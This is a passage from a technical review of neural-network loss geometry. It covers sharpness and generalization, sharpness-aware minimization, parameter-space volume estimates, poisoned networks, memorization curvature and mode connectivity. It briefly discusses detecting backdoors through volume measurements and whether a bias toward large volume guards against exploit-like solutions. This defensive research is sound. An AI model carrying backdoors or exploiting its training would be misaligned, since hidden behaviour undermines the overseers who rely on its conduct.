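The first large comparison supported a link between flatness and generalization. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures that might predict generalization, and *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) notes that measures of sharpness predicted it best. But the comparison used convolutional networks trained on small images.

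Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test with adaptive sharpness on larger networks, mostly transformers. They measured the rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is 1 if the sharper of two networks always has the higher test error and −1 if it always has the lower.

- Among 56 image transformers with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%, the correlation was near zero or negative.
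- They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ordinary photographs. Sharpness did not predict which had the lowest error on such photographs. On unusual images, such as sketches, the *flatter* versions consistently did worse.
- Among 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04. On one test of unusual sentences, their errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

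To check whether size or architecture was responsible, they trained 200 convolutional networks and 200 transformers on small photographs and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation, sharper ones generalized worse. Across all the convolutional networks, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they normalized the outputs. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68. Sharpness mostly tracked the learning rate, which helps generalization in some settings and harms it in others.

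A simple model suggests that no single measure of sharpness could work for every dataset. In a network that multiplies each input by uᵢvᵢ and adds up the results, one form of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |uᵢvᵢ|, and another equals the largest of them. The sum is a good guide to generalization if only a few inputs matter, and the largest value is a good guide if many inputs matter about equally.

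These results are strong evidence against the general claim that flatter minima generalize better. They are weaker evidence against the volume hypothesis, because neither the steepest direction nor the average curvature determines the volume. The comparisons were also mostly among networks produced by ordinary training, while the volume hypothesis is mainly meant to explain why training avoids networks that generalize far worse.

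Later work adds to the doubts about flatness. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) finds that both sharp and flat networks can generalize perfectly on synthetic tasks, depending on the shape of the boundary they have to learn. Fan and colleagues trained networks on all 60,000 MNIST digits and on 1% of them, then measured the low-loss region around each network using only the loss on the 1%. The networks trained on all the digits had smaller regions and generalized much better. Flat-minima theory predicts the opposite, but the result agrees with the volume hypothesis because training on the 1% always ended in the larger regions.

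### Sharpness-aware minimization

The theory also led to a training method, SAM, introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). SAM minimizes the loss and its sharpness together. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. SAM often improves test accuracy, which looks like evidence that flatness causes generalization.

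*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) tested this explanation on a task simple enough for proofs. Each example has 30 inputs, all either −1 or 1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. The networks had one hidden layer of ReLU units and were trained on 100 examples. Wen and colleagues measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

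If the hidden units have no bias terms and there is enough training data, all of the flattest networks that fit the data generalize, and SAM finds one. With bias terms, some of the flattest networks only memorize. Such a network has a separate hidden unit for each training example, active only on that example, and outputs 0 for every unseen input. Another network is exactly as flat but computes the true rule with four units, one for each combination of the first two inputs. In both networks, every training example activates exactly one unit. The trace at a perfect fit depends only on how the outputs for the training examples respond to the weights, so it cannot distinguish the two networks. In the experiment, SAM reached a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but generalized much worse.

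Wen and colleagues then added a simple form of layer normalization, which rescales the activity of the hidden units. Memorizing networks were still among the flattest, but this time SAM found networks that generalized almost perfectly, so something besides flatness must have led it to them. Volume alone does not explain why SAM succeeded with normalization and failed without it. A network that uses only four units may have a large volume because the other units are largely free to vary, but that is true in both cases.

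### Measuring the radius in random directions

Huang and colleagues estimated volume without using the Hessian. From a trained network, they moved the weights in a straight line in a random direction until the loss reached 0.1, and recorded the distance *r*. They repeated this for 3,000 directions. If *r*(*u*) is the distance in direction *u*, the volume is

$$V=\omega_n\,\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[r(u)^n\right]$$

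The formula is exact if the straight line from the center to each point in the low-loss region stays inside the region. Otherwise, it omits the points whose line from the center leaves the region.

The average is the real difficulty. In an ellipsoid with half-widths *R*i, the distance in direction *u* satisfies

$$\frac{1}{r(u)^2}=\sum_i\frac{u_i^2}{R_i^2}$$

In high dimensions, a random direction has a small component along every axis, with each *u*i² about 1/*n* on average. So 1/*r*² is nearly always close to the average of the 1/*R*i², and *r*² is close to the harmonic mean of the squared half-widths. But the volume depends on the product of the half-widths, and so on their geometric mean, which is larger than *r* unless the half-widths are all equal.

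Suppose an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions has half-widths of 10 along half its axes and 1 along the rest. The geometric mean of the half-widths is 3.16, but the distance from the center to the boundary is about 1.41 in almost every random direction. Volume scales with the 1,000th power of length, so an estimate from sampled directions is too small by a factor of about 10^352. Averaging the 1,000th power of the distance over all directions would give the exact volume, but nearly all of that average comes from directions so rare that 3,000 samples will not include one.

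The error also depends on shape. A ball of radius 3.16 has the same volume as this ellipsoid, but the method, which measures the ball correctly, would estimate the ball's volume to be 10^352 times the ellipsoid's. Two trained networks may therefore get different estimates because of a difference in volume or a difference in how unequal the half-widths are.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the largest distance in the sample dominates the estimate, so a small region can look large if one sampled direction lines up with a flat axis. They defend the method for comparing networks because the differences they found were mostly larger than the errors, and 50 directions gave the same trends as 500. Repeating the measurement shows that the sampling noise is small, but it does not detect an error due to the region's shape, because that error would be similar in every repetition.

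### The Pythia estimate

Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the extra sampling. In effect, they change the coordinates so that the region is closer to a ball, without changing its volume. For an ellipsoid, with the ideal change of coordinates, any one direction would give the exact volume. For large networks, they estimate the curvature along each weight from the averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already keeps.

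Scherlis and Belrose can compare versions of the method without knowing the true volume, because the larger of two estimates is almost certainly the more accurate. By Markov's inequality, the probability of overestimating by a factor of *k* or more is at most 1/*k*, so an overestimate by 100 orders of magnitude is practically impossible. Underestimates by millions of orders of magnitude are normal. On a network with 4,810 weights, coordinates based on the full Hessian hardly improved the estimate, while those based only on its diagonal improved it a lot. The researchers found this surprising and could not fully explain it.

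They also replaced uniform volume with volume under the Gaussian distribution used for initialization, because uniform volume is infinite when some weights can change without any effect. For example, the weights from a pixel that is blank in every image can take any value.

Finally, Scherlis and Belrose defined the region by the network's predictions instead of its loss. They compared predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The region consists of the weights, reachable in a straight line from the trained network's weights, for which this divergence from the trained network's predictions averages less than 0.01 nats. A region with a loss cutoff can also contain networks that fit the data in other ways. They expect both kinds of region to give similar results, because the Hessian of the loss is closely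 related to that of the KL divergence.

This method produced the estimate for Pythia 31M, about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), with the divergence measured on 20 passages of text. The estimate fell throughout training, steeply at first, as expected if a network that has learned more takes longer to describe. In another experiment, an image network deliberately trained to generalize badly ended with a smaller volume than one trained normally.

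The Pythia figure depends strongly on the cutoff. The estimates followed a power law, under which making the cutoff 100 times stricter lowers the probability by another 31 million orders of magnitude. The figure also works out to about 39 bits per weight, which is surprisingly many because rounding weights to 16 bits usually has little effect on a language model's behavior. Either the estimated probability is still far too low, or training moved many weights to values that the initialization distribution hardly ever produces. Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

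### The local learning coefficient

Another approach is to measure how fast the volume shrinks instead of how large it is. Let *V*(*c*) be the volume of the weights near a minimum whose loss is within *c* of the lowest value. As *c* goes to zero,

$$V(c)\sim c^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent *λ* is the local learning coefficient. (This *λ* is not an eigenvalue.) If all *n* directions are curved, every half-width is proportional to √*c*, so *λ* = *n*/2. Flat directions make it smaller. For the one-weight loss *x*⁴, which is flatter at the bottom than a quadratic, *λ* is 1/4 instead of 1/2.

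The objection of Dinh and colleagues does not apply to the coefficient. In the example with *ab* = 1, the low-loss weights near any point on the curve form a strip whose width is proportional to √*c*. The strip is narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but *λ* is 1/2 at both points. More generally, a smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a roughly constant factor, which does not affect the exponent.

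However, *λ* leaves out all such constant factors, which can be enormous. Suppose *V*(*c*) is *c*^10 around one minimum and 10^−30 × *c*^5 around another. The second has the lower coefficient, but at *c* = 0.01 the first has 10^20 times as much volume. The second becomes larger only when *c* is below one millionth. The coefficient therefore determines which region is larger only in the limit of very small *c*, the limit that the free-energy formula of Bayesian statistics uses. Scherlis and Belrose want to compare unrelated networks at ordinary cutoffs, so they need *V*(*c*) itself.

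The two approaches also give different exponents. On Pythia, the estimated volume shrank as *c*^(*n*/2), as if every direction were curved, while measured learning coefficients are lower than *n*/2. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that their use of KL divergence or of the Gaussian prior is the cause. The radius method may also be responsible. In a quadratic bowl where half the directions are flat, a random direction still has some component along the curved ones, so the radius along it is proportional to √*c*. An estimate based on *r*^*n* therefore shrinks as *c*^(*n*/2), even though the true Gaussian volume shrinks only as *c*^(*n*/4).

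## Whether memorizing and badly generalizing solutions occupy less volume

If volume explains why training avoids bad solutions, networks that fit the training data but fail on new inputs should occupy much less of parameter space than networks that generalize. Ordinary training seldom produces networks that fail this way, so researchers have to create them deliberately to measure the volume around them.

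### Networks trained to fail

*Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* produced bad solutions by adding misleading examples to the training set. It explains their rarity by arguing that the basins of attraction of good minima fill nearly all of parameter space. As evidence, it reports that ordinary training always ended at a network that generalized, in six runs from each of four initialization distributions. But a minimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training reaches it, so the argument does little more than restate that result, without explaining it.

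Huang and colleagues measured low-loss regions instead of catchments. To build a bad network, they minimized the loss

$$L=\frac{1-\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{D_t}-\log p\;+\;\frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{D_p}-\log(1-p)$$

where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct label, *D*t is the training set and *D*p is a "poison" set of further examples. The first part is the usual loss. The second part is near zero only if the network gives the correct labels in the poison set almost no probability. A network with enough weights can bring both parts close to zero, and raising *β* makes it generalize worse.

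Networks that generalized worse had smaller low-loss regions. On photographs of house numbers, the regions around networks that generalized well had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of those around networks that generalized badly. In a network with 270,000 weights, the size of the one trained on small photographs, a region only needs to be about 9% wider in every direction to have this much more volume.

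The bad networks were also close to the path that ordinary training took. Huang and colleagues trained a network on the swiss roll, a task in which two classes of points form interlocking spirals, and saved its weights after every tenth pass through the data. They then started the poisoned training from each set of saved weights. Near every set, they found a network that fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new points, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary run went past all of these networks and ended at 98.5%.

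This supports the idea that bad solutions are hard to find because they occupy little volume, not because they are far away. But it compares only single regions. With ten classes, there are 10^10,000 ways to label 10,000 unseen images, and nearly all of them are mostly wrong. A gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude between one good region and one bad region therefore doesn't guarantee that good solutions have more total volume. The regions around poisoned networks may also be more uneven, which would lower their estimated volume.

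Scherlis and Belrose ran their version of the experiment on ConvNeXt Atto, an image network with 3.4 million weights. For much of training, the poisoned network had a larger local volume than the unpoisoned network, but it ended with a smaller one. The order reversed at around step 30,000, when the poisoned network's loss on ordinary test images began to diverge strongly from its loss on the poison set.

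They attribute this to how much each network had learned. Early on, the poison term slowed learning on all the data, and a network that has learned less has a larger local volume. Later, the poisoned network overfit, which required more precise weights and therefore a smaller local volume. The volume hypothesis compares networks that fit the data about equally well, so the early period is not evidence against it. But the early period does show that a large local volume does not indicate good generalization while a network is still learning.

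Scherlis and Belrose found the final difference even when they used only clean training images, on which the two networks behaved almost identically. They hope that such measurements could eventually reveal backdoors or other hidden behavior. However, they had a normal network for comparison, while a developer with a single network would first need to know what volume to expect from a normal one.

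### Small regions that generalize well

Fan and colleagues trained badly generalizing networks more simply, by adding mislabeled examples to 6,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs. They then measured the size of the low-loss region using only the correctly labeled examples. Adding mislabeled examples equal to about 3% of the original set was enough to make the region noticeably smaller. The exceptions were a few of the photograph runs that used little mislabeled data, which they attribute to low test accuracy and errors in the volume estimate.

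Adding *correctly* labeled data also led to smaller regions. Networks trained on all of the digits occupied smaller regions than networks trained on 1% of them. The region was also smaller for a network trained on all 60,000 digits than for one trained on only 60, whether measured by the shortest, average or longest distance that the weights could move in random directions. Yet the network trained on 60 digits had a test accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for the network trained on all of them.

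Both very bad and very good solutions can have small volumes. Fan and colleagues conclude that a small volume means training is unlikely to find the solution with the data it has. More data changes which solutions are relatively large because it eliminates many that were larger before.

The toy unit with 27 settings works the same way. After two training examples, a posterior sampler picks "copy *x*2" one time in 15. A third example, (0,1)→1, eliminates "always 0" and AND. "Copy *x*2" still has one setting, but only one other function remains, also with one setting, so the chance of picking "copy *x*2" rises to one in two. The volume of "copy *x*2" doesn't depend on whether it is the true rule or a serious mistake.

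A solution's small volume isn't enough to show that it is exploit-like. If the designers want something difficult, the intended solution may also occupy a small volume, and a bias toward larger volumes then protects against the exploit only if the exploit's volume is even smaller.

Fan and colleagues found that adding mislabeled data shrank the region more than adding the same amount of correct data. They infer that networks in most small regions generalize badly and those in a few generalize extremely well, which makes the good ones hard to find. When the training set was fixed, networks in larger regions usually generalized better. Sharpness-aware minimization and small batches both led to larger regions and higher test accuracy. Larger volume therefore goes with better generalization when networks are trained differently on the same data, but with worse generalization when they differ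 in how much data they saw.

These results concern single regions. Pakman and colleagues counted all networks that fit the training data and found that few generalized much better or much worse than the typical one. As the training set grew, the counts fell off more steeply around the peak for every architecture and both datasets. This agrees with Fan and colleagues' account, although the counts are only relative and don't show how fast the total volume shrinks.

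### Volume and the amount of data

On image tasks, the size of the region that training finds follows a simple rule. If *D* is the number of training examples and *r* is the largest distance the weights can move in any of the sampled directions before the loss passes the cutoff, Fan and colleagues find that

$$r\propto D^{\alpha}$$

with a negative exponent *α*. The rule holds over three orders of magnitude in *D*. The table shows how much of the original distance remains after a thousandfold increase in data.

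| Data | Network | *α* | Distance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Fully connected | −0.18 | 28% |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | −0.09 | 55% |
| Pictures of clothing | Fully connected | −0.37 | 8% |
| Small photographs | Fully connected | −0.34 | 10% |
| Small photographs | Convolutional | −0.23 | 20% |

The fully connected network for digits has about 235,000 weights, so shrinking a region to 28% of its width in every direction reduces its volume by about 129,000 orders of magnitude.

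Fan and colleagues noticed that architectures and training methods that generalize better tend to have exponents closer to zero. They suggest that the loss on a small dataset then already resembles the loss on all possible data, so adding data changes the loss less. But the exponent depends on how they measured it. For the fully connected network on digits, lowering the loss cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the exponent from −0.18 to −0.26, and omitting filter normalization changed it to −0.09. These changes are about as large as the difference between the two architectures.

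The rule may also describe average curvature rather than volume. In a quadratic bowl with many dimensions, the distance to the edge in a random direction depends almost entirely on the average curvature. An exponent of −0.18 could therefore mean only that average curvature grows roughly as *D*^0.37, while volume follows some other rule.

More data almost always made a given network's region smaller. Fan and colleagues produced an exception with a network trained on a digit dataset in which some classes were much more common than others. Its region was larger on the full dataset than on a smaller, balanced one. This is possible because the cutoff applies to the *average* loss, which falls if the network does well on most of the added examples.

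The pattern did not hold for the swiss roll or for modular arithmetic, where the network must calculate with remainders after division by 97. With enough training data, trained networks sometimes occupied smaller regions than networks trained on even more data. Neither task showed a power law.

Fan and colleagues respond that these small regions may be numerous, in which case training could still favor the solutions with the most total volume. They also note that in these tasks the volume varied about as much between random seeds as between dataset sizes. Both points are reasonable, but they didn't count the regions. Without a count, measurements of single regions can support the volume hypothesis when the trained network has the largest region, but can't refute it when another solution's region is larger.

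### Volume during delayed generalization

A network trained on modular arithmetic can fit its training examples while its test accuracy stays low for many more passes through the data and then suddenly rises, a pattern called grokking. If volume drives generalization, one might expect training to move the network through memorizing solutions that occupy little volume until it reaches a generalizing solution that occupies much more.

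Fan and colleagues found the opposite, that volume fell as the network came to generalize. They extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through a training set containing about a third of all possible examples. The training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose sharply and the volume fell steadily, even while test accuracy was flat. The same happened with slightly less data. On handwritten digits, where there was no delayed generalization, extra training barely changed the volume.

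Fan and colleagues think this contradicts the theory that flat minima generalize better but fits the volume hypothesis, because training found the larger region first. The hypothesis doesn't explain why training then moved to a smaller region. A posterior sampler would not tend to move from a large region to a smaller one that fits equally well, so something else must favor the later solution. There might be many more regions like it, or its loss might be slightly lower. Fan and colleagues also trained with AdamW, which pulls the weights toward zero at every step, but their measure of volume ignores how far a region is from zero.

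The networks that generalize may still be simple in the sense of being compressible. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks became more compressible during grokking, although they find that local volume shrinks. Local volume is a poor measure of simplicity, at least on this task.

### Bad solutions reached from bad starts

Huang and colleagues needed a special loss to reach networks that generalize badly, but Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, reached such networks with the ordinary loss and the correct labels by changing only the starting point. They first trained each network on randomly labeled copies of the training images, with some pixels blanked out, and then continued training with the correct labels. They tested four architectures on four image datasets.

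The table shows average test accuracies for one of the architectures, ResNet18, on small photographs. Training accuracy was at or very near 100% in every case.

| Training method | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

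(Momentum carries part of each step into the next.) Plain SGD found a network that fit the correct labels but kept much of the damage. Any one of the three additions removed most of it.

If plain SGD sampled the posterior, the starting point would stop mattering after enough training. Here it still made a difference of 29 percentage points after 350 passes through the data, which is strong evidence against the sampling claim for runs of practical length. The result doesn't contradict the basin claim, which covers only starting points drawn from the initialization distribution, because that distribution is extremely unlikely to produce weights that have memorized random labels. But when training starts from a network that has already learned something else, volume under the initialization distribution may not indicate which solution training will reach.

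Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved, as a fraction of the size of the final weights. From a random start, plain SGD moved the weights about 0.95 to fit the correct labels and 0.87 to fit random ones. From the bad start, it moved them only 0.21 to fit the correct labels, so it seems to have stopped at the first fit it reached.

With all three additions, the relative distance from the bad start was 12.4. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an escape to a distant part of parameter space, but a ratio that large is possible only if the starting weights were at least 11 times as large as the final ones. So much of the movement was shrinkage, probably due to weight decay. Because weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior, the result is compatible with a version of the volume hypothesis in which the prior continues to act during training.

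### Curvature around memorized examples

A network that generalizes well overall can still memorize some of its training examples. Researchers have studied this using the curvature of the loss on single examples. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured curvature with respect to the *input*. They kept the weights fixed, changed the pixels of an image slightly and measured how quickly the gradient of the loss changed.

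Garg and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some images, trained a network until it had memorized them, and ranked all the images by curvature averaged over training. With 1% of labels wrong, a mislabeled photograph had a higher curvature than a correctly labeled one 97.4% of the time in a dataset with ten classes and 90.9% in one with 100 classes. With 10% wrong, these figures fell to 92.9% and 84.3%. The method also exposed real errors in ImageNet, where 45 of the 100 photographs with the highest curvature were duplicates with conflicting labels.

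Their scores broadly matched memorization scores that Feldman and Zhang calculated by training thousands of networks with and without particular examples. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) reports a roughly linear relation between the two kinds of score, after grouping images with similar memorization scores.

The relation between curvature and memorization can fail for single examples. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, studied image-generating networks that sometimes copy their training data. The average loss curvature over training images rose as copying increased, and it diverged from the average over new images when copying began to accelerate. But the loss curvature for a single image did not predict how often the network copied it.

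None of this measures volume in parameter space. An image can have high input curvature because it is close to a boundary between classes, whether the network occupies a large or small region of parameter space.

### Memorization and reasoning in language models

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) examines the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. It builds on earlier findings that the loss on a single memorized example is sharp, so small changes to certain weights make the network forget it. But different examples depend on different directions in parameter space. When the loss is averaged over all the data, it looks flat along each of these directions but stays curved along directions that many examples share.

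For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and a direction used to memorize one of them has a curvature of 100 on that example and zero on the rest. Its average curvature is 0.1. A shared direction with a curvature of 1 on every example has an average curvature of 1, ten times as high.

Merullo and colleagues looked for such directions in OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. They approximated the Hessian of individual weight matrices, using the typical inputs to each matrix and the typical gradients at its output. They then removed the flattest directions from some matrices in three layers, keeping 60% of the total curvature.

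The model completed 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% after it. On famous quotations, which were not used to choose the edit, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, rose from 19.0 to 22.8 on other text. The edit affected other abilities very unevenly.

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
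|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorized its arithmetic or precise calculation needs rarely used directions for other reasons. The edit may also not need curvature, since a cruder method that just removed the smallest components of a few weight matrices reduced recitation almost as much (to 3.0% and 17.5%) with about the same perplexity.

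In an image network trained with 10% of its labels wrong, the curvature-based edit cut the share of mislabeled images that the network gave their wrong training label from 81.6% to 3.5%. It raised the share given their correct label from 10.5% to 66.5%, while the crude edit raised it only to 58.9%. The weights evidently contained the general rule alongside the memorized exceptions.

The volume of a whole solution depends on all its directions together. Merullo and colleagues compared directions within one network, so their finding that memorizing directions are flatter does not show that memorizing solutions are larger, which would contradict the volume hypothesis. In the example with 1,000 training examples, curvature in the *total* loss is 100 along each memorizing direction and 1,000 along the shared one. With weight decay of strength 1, Smith and Le's formula reduces log volume by half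 the logarithm of each curvature, or about 2.3 nats for each memorizing direction and 3.5 nats for the shared one. A network that memorizes all 1,000 examples separately needs 1,000 such directions and loses about 2,300 nats, while one that fits them all with a single shared rule loses 3.5. The memorizing solution would therefore occupy far less volume, even though each direction it uses is flatter.

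## How solutions are connected: low-loss paths and permutation symmetry

Measuring the region around one trained network doesn't show how many other regions contain networks that behave the same way. Those regions are hard to count because a curved path of equally good networks may connect two trained networks that look like separate solutions. Networks may also be far apart in parameter space only because their hidden units are in a different order.

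### Loss barriers and curved paths

The usual test of whether two networks share a basin is to mix their weights. If the networks have weights *w*A and *w*B, the mixtures (1 − *t*)*w*A + *t* *w*B, with *t* between 0 and 1, lie on the straight line between them. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the matching mixture of the losses at the two ends:

$$B=\max_{0\le t\le 1}\Big[L\big((1-t)w_A+t\,w_B\big)-(1-t)L(w_A)-t\,L(w_B)\Big]$$

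*L* is now the average loss per example. Two networks are linearly mode connected ("mode" is another word for a minimum) if their losses are similar and the barrier between them is close to zero.

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a loss barrier on the straight line between them. In the two-weight example where every point with *ab* = 1 is a perfect fit, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are two such networks. Halfway between them, at (5.5, 0.55), the product is about 3 and the loss is 2.05. The curve *ab* = 1 also joins them, and the loss is zero everywhere along it.

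*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov et al., 2018) and *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler et al., 2018) found similar curves between real image networks trained from different random starts. The loss was almost constant along these simple curves, while the straight lines between the same networks crossed barriers of higher loss. One way to find such a curve is to add a third set of weights as a bend between the two networks, then train the bend until the loss is low along the whole path.

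The number of basins therefore depends on how a basin is defined. These image networks all lie in one basin if low-loss paths of any shape can connect its points, but in several if the paths must be straight.

### When a run settles on a region

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested when during training a network's final linearly connected region is fixed. They trained a network partway, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different random batches and image alterations. They measured test error along the line between the two trained networks and counted a rise of less than 2% as no barrier.

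| Network | Images | Share of training after which copies end up connected |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When the researchers made the copies at initialization, the error on the line between the trained copies rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet. Copies made later had less training left, which might have kept them from moving apart, but training them for the full time made no difference in the two networks tested.

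Two runs from the same starting weights can therefore end in different linearly connected regions, so a region's catchment has a sharp edge only if training is noiseless. If training favors larger regions of this kind, it must do so within the first few percent of a run on small photographs, or the first fifth on ImageNet. After that, batch noise can still affect which function within the region the run learns.

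### Reordering the hidden units

Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, because each unit in the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of three units has six possible orders, and a layer of 512 units has 512!, or about 10^1,166. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number of possible orders across all layers of ResNet50, a common image network, at 10^55,109.

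These copies seldom change which solution has more volume. Random initialization treats all units in a layer alike, so every copy of a region has the same prior volume. If the region around a network has volume *v* and none of its copies overlap, their total volume is 512! × *v*. The same factor multiplies the volume of any other solution in the same architecture, including one that memorizes, so the ratio of the two volumes stays the same.

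Estimates of a function's prior volume from random sampling include all the permuted copies of a network. Estimates made by sampling the neighborhood of one network leave them out, but the correction can be relatively small. Scherlis and Belrose's figure for Pythia 31M was 360 million orders of magnitude, and even a correction as large as ResNet50's would change it by 0.015%.

The factor does not cancel when one solution has repeated or unused units and the other doesn't. Suppose a layer has three units, and two of them stay off whatever their other weights are. The units can be ordered in six ways, but this gives only three separate regions, because swapping the two unused units leads back into the same region. If 500 of 512 units are off, the number of separate regions is 512!/500!, about 3 × 10^32 instead of 10^1,166. Identical units reduce the number in the same way.

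The solution with 500 unused units may still have a huge total volume, since many of its weights can vary freely. But comparing its region with just one region of a solution in which all 512 units do different things would overstate its advantage by a factor of 500! (about 2,600 nats). This could affect comparisons like the one by Huang and colleagues if networks that generalize badly use more of their units.

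### The conjecture of a single basin

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that barriers appear between independent runs because the networks order their units differently. If we reorder one network's units suitably, the straight line to the other network should have no barrier. If the conjecture holds, SGD nearly always finds the same basin, apart from the order of the units.

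Their evidence was mostly indirect. The barriers between independently trained networks resembled the barriers between a network and randomly reordered copies of itself. Ainsworth and colleagues object that this would also be true if every solution had a barrier to every other, and developed three ways to find a suitable order:

- Activation matching runs both networks on the training data and pairs units that respond similarly.
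- Weight matching pairs units with similar weights. Finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time. It needs no data and takes seconds.
- The third method searches for the order that gives the lowest loss at the midpoint between the networks. It works best but is by far the most expensive.

All three removed the barrier between networks trained on handwritten digits. Ainsworth and colleagues also removed it between two ResNets trained on small photographs, but only when the ResNets were very wide. According to *BUMP* (2026), this worked only for networks with layer normalization that were 16 to 32 times wider than usual, and Jordan and colleagues later extended it to networks with other kinds of normalization and to networks without normalization. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67%.

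The methods also failed on narrow networks, early in training, and at some learning rates. They failed on ConvNeXt too, which has unusually few permutation symmetries and is the type of network that Scherlis and Belrose used for their poisoning experiment.

A failed search is weak evidence against the conjecture because nobody can try 10^55,109 orders. Successful searches don't fully establish it either, because they connect networks only in pairs (*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, 2024). If we reorder networks B and C to each match A, there may still be a barrier between the reordered B and C. If all three were in one convex basin, a single order for each network would remove every barrier. The same paper finds that barriers among three networks shrink as the networks get wider, which suggests that such orders may exist under some conditions.

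For networks without nonlinear units, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a related result that allows curved paths. In the example with *ab* = 1, the perfect fits form two separate curves, one with both numbers positive and one with both negative. The perfect fits of larger linear networks with invertible weight matrices are also split into separate pieces, but if each hidden layer has at least two units, reordering the units can move a network from one piece to another. A path of perfect fits therefore joins any two perfect fits after a suitable reordering.

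The conjecture covers only solutions that SGD finds. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a case in which no reordering of hidden units connects two good solutions by a low-loss path. They attribute single basins to an implicit bias of SGD rather than to the architecture. Under the volume hypothesis, SGD could instead miss the unusual solutions because they have very little volume. The counterexample doesn't distinguish between these explanations because Ainsworth and colleagues didn't measure volume in it.

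### Transformers

Reordering units is not enough to connect transformers, the networks behind modern language models, so Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) used additional symmetries in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*. A transformer's layers all read from and add to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Rotating the coordinates of this list doesn't change the output if the surrounding weights are adjusted to match. The researchers learned a rotation and an order for the units and attention heads by minimizing the loss near the midpoint between two networks.

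| Method | Barrier, image transformer | Barrier, small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The image transformers classified small photographs, and the GPT-2 models were six-layer language models trained on books. The remaining barrier of 0.41 between the language models is much smaller than 4.35, but it still corresponds to about 50% higher perplexity. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts, *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that reordering alone is enough.

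Unlike reorderings, rotations are continuous, so they produce an unbroken family of equivalent networks instead of separate copies. The size of this family depends on the weights. For example, a point twice as far from the center of rotation traces a circle twice as long. Rotations therefore don't necessarily multiply the volume of every solution by the same factor.

### Text classifiers with different strategies

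Most of these networks learned the same task from the same data and probably perform it in similar ways. To draw conclusions about exploits, we need to know whether barriers separate networks that fit the data by *different* strategies.

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined 100 copies of the language model BERT, each trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training data and the random initial weights of the last layer.

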